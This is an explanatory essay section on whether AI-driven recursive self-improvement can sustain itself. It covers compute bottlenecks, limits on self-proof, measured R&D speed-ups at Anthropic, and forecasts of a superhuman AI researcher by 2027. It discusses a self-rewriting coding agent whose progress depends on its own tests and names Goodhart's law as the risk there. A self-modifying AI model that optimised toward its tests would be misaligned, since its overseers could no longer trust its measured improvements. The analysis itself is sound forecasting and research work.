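The best-known evidence that ideas become harder to find comes from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who reported in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This need not stop the loop, because r can stay well above 1 even as ideas become much harder to find. Over the same period, chip density doubled some 20 times while research effort doubled only about four times, so r was about 5. Their figures for the American economy as a whole imply an r of only about a third, so the result depends heavily on the field.

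The philosopher David Thorstad uses such findings in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that it is extraordinary to claim that acceleration would continue over many generations of machines, and that defenders of this claim have offered little evidence. He also points out that exponential growth in computation has brought only linear improvement in tasks such as chess and weather forecasting.

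Whether an improvement counts as linear depends on the scale. In chess, every 400 rating points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in those odds. For AI that does AI research, the relevant measure is how much research a better system gets done. Thorstad's point about the burden of proof is stronger, but it applies to acceleration that lasts for a very long time. A few rapid doublings might be enough to get from human-level AI researchers to superintelligence, even if growth slowed soon afterwards.

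In a 2017 essay, Chollet makes a related argument from the history of science. Science already improves itself, because its discoveries give scientists better instruments, computers and methods. Yet Chollet argues that it advances at a roughly constant pace while the number of scientists grows exponentially. The comparison omits that AI research by AI would improve the researchers themselves, whereas a physicist in 2000 had much better tools than one in 1900 but the same kind of brain. Chollet also argues that when one part of a system improves, another part becomes the bottleneck, and better researchers do not remove that problem.

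### Experiments as a bottleneck

Testing ideas in AI research takes computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went on final training runs, and the rest on experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If a million AI systems did research on one company's chips, they might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

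How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily thinking can replace experiments. At σ = 0 the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and the higher σ is, the more easily one replaces the other. If L is the amount of research labour, E the computation for experiments, and both have equal shares, then research output is

Y = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

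For σ = 0.5, this becomes Y = 2 / (1/L + 1/E). If E stays at 1 and L grows without limit, 1/L approaches 0 and Y approaches 2, so unlimited researchers would at most double the output. Amdahl's law gives the same limit when half the work cannot be sped up. At σ = 1, the formula is instead Y = √(L × E).

| Research labour | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
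| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| unlimited | 2 | unlimited | unlimited |

Output has a ceiling whenever σ is below 1, but the ceiling rises steeply as σ approaches 1. At σ = 0.8, unlimited researchers would multiply output by 16.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and fitted two versions of the formula. In the baseline version, labour and computation were good substitutes, which would let the loop continue. The second version accounts for the growing size of the leading models, because an experiment near that size costs more every year. In this version, labour and computation were complements, so extra researchers would soon stop helping. Which version is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from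 small experiments, and that can't be determined from four companies' spending records. The data also come from a time when people did nearly all the research, and AI researchers might design cheaper experiments or waste fewer of them.

Amdahl's law also limits a loop in which AI keeps improving only some parts of a model's software. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares current agents to a robot that picks the low-hanging fruit. The robot quickly brings in a large harvest, but further progress then depends on reaching the higher branches. A burst of improvements therefore doesn't show that the next burst will be as large.

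### What a system can prove about itself

Self-improvement also has mathematical limits. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites. It makes a change only after proving, from axioms about its own code and surroundings, that the change will bring more expected reward than continuing to search for a better one. If the axioms are true, every rewrite is therefore an improvement.

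A machine that changes itself only when it can prove the change is an improvement would rarely change anything. Some improvements can't be proved to be improvements, as one would expect from Gödel's theorem, and even where a proof exists, finding it for a large program in an uncertain world is hopeless in practice. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a further difficulty in 2013. A consistent system of the kind Gödel studied can't prove that everything it proves is true, so the machine can't prove in general that a successor reasoning from the same axioms is trustworthy.

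These are limits on guaranteed improvement, but engineers usually test a new design rather than prove that it is better. In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues took this approach with their "Darwin Gödel Machine", a coding agent that repeatedly rewrote its own software and kept a growing collection of versions, each tested on programming tasks. Its score on one benchmark rose from 20 to 50 per cent, although the language model inside the agent never changed. This approach is only as reliable as its tests, so the main worry becomes Goodhart's law rather than Gödel's theorem.

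Information theory sets a limit on learning from one's own output. Let W be the facts about the world that a model might know, M the model, and M′ a successor trained only on what M writes. Then

I(W; M′) ≤ I(W; M),

where I is the amount of information, in bits, that the model carries about those facts. A closed loop can't discover the result of an experiment that nobody has run. It can still become much more skilled, because skill often consists in working out what known facts imply. The rules of chess contain everything needed to find the best move, and AlphaZero became superhuman by computing with those rules. An automated AI laboratory wouldn't be a closed loop anyway, since every training run yields new information about how networks learn.

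A model that trains on whichever of its own answers it grades highest can improve only while it grades answers better than it writes them. Yuda Song and colleagues named this difference the generation-verification gap in 2024. Once the gap has closed, the model needs outside feedback or more computation for grading each answer to keep improving.

### Measurements of AI's effect on research

In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects took 19 per cent longer with AI than without it, though they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. METR (2026) found signs of a speed-up with later tools, but by then the trial had become unreliable, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI.

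Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the merged code. Anthropic says the eightfold figure overstates the gain in productivity because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. Human review of the code has become a bottleneck.

Other tests in the same publication are closer to research. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small network and asks it to make the program faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The gain depends on how inefficient the starting program is, so this result is no reason to expect real training runs to become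 52 times faster.

Anthropic also tested models' judgement by asking what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the work turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 per cent of the time.

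In another experiment, agents worked on using a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computation. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

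The broadest measurement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, studied internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have gained points on the company's version of Epoch AI's index 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The index consists of well-specified tasks, so the result is weak evidence about open-ended work.

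### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

AI's contribution to the measured rise in scores is an estimate. METR guessed that AI causes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and called this judgement substantially uncertain. Outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protect information that could help its competitors.

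*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) disputes the 80 per cent figure for AI's share of the acceleration. If AI makes researchers more productive, each of them can make good use of more experiments, so Anthropic had a strong reason to expand its computing power for research at the same time. Once Tadepalli allows for that expansion, AI's share falls below half. This matters for the loop because a company can't keep multiplying its chips as quickly as it copies software, so any acceleration that came from extra chips is harder to repeat.

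If METR is right about AI's share, researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two, for reasons Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on both training computation and better methods. If both used to contribute equally and computation still grows at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double overall progress. Research also needs experiments, so adding labour alone brings diminishing returns. If progress in methods depends on the square root of labour, tripling that progress takes nine times the labour. New ideas also get harder to find, which raises the figure further, and Cotra's very uncertain estimate is about ten. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that labour must speed up about five times to double progress.

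Staff reports fit these figures, but they are weak evidence, as METR's trial showed how wrong such impressions can be. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. According to Cotra, the figure in informal reports is now about twelve for internal models. METR (2026) tried to estimate the speed-up more objectively from the eightfold increase in code. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, the standard formula gives a speed-up of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Allowing for AI to help more with unimportant code lowers this to between 2.3 and 2.7, and it would be lower still if AI writes longer code to do the same job.

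*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates how much AI must raise research productivity for the loop to sustain itself. Multiplying effective computation by e, or about 2.7, raises a model's score on Epoch AI's index by about 6.5 points. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself when each point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. Even if productivity quadrupled over those 16 points, the gain would be only about 9 per cent per point. The paper concludes that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger. The paper was out by July, more than three months before METR's assessment. If staff productivity really tripled, from four to twelve times the old level, the loop would have passed the threshold unless the models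 also gained more than about seven points.

A doubled pace of research does not prove that a self-sustaining loop exists. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains the difference using a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for infections. If it is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI, and if it is below 1, the effects die away. A useful new tool can speed up research once while the number stays below 1, and the number can also pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. Better evidence of a self-sustaining loop would be a pace that keeps rising from one generation of models to the next while computation grows no faster than before. Mowshowitz (2026), summarising METR's assessment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would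 prevent further acceleration, although one year is a short time in which to see them.

### Forecasts for 2027 and after

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its forecasts sharply after METR's assessment. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had written in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly moved. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

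Their main input is METR's guess about AI's share. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the 0.9 increase in METR's figure of 1.9, it has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November. Models that they adjusted to fit the new figure predict a superhuman AI researcher as early as February 2027, while extending the trend in staff's estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Several of these methods use data from Anthropic, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If Tadepalli is right about computation, the speed-up from AI is much smaller and the forecasts have much less support.

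Forecasts have varied widely over little more than a year. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing one parameter of the AI Futures Project's earlier model could move its forecast for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The table also includes a METR survey and a prediction by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast |
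|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | experts in METR's survey | 20% chance that effective computation will be growing three times as fast by 2029 |
| August 2025 | superforecasters in METR's survey | 8% chance of the same |
| February 2026 | METR | 99% of AI research automated in about 2032 |
| May 2026 | Jack Clark | 60% chance by the end of 2028 of AI that could build its own successor |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 |

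In the post that disclosed the recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, Pachocki wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. Pretraining research resembles mathematics in that a computer can measure exactly how much a new method lowers the loss. But checking a proof takes little computing power, while testing a pretraining method at full scale means training a large model, and some methods that look ordinary in small tests turn out to be the best in large ones. If AI systems produced a thousand promising ideas a day, most would have to wait for a test. An avalanche is therefore much more likely if AI can learn to predict from small experiments which ideas will work at full scale.
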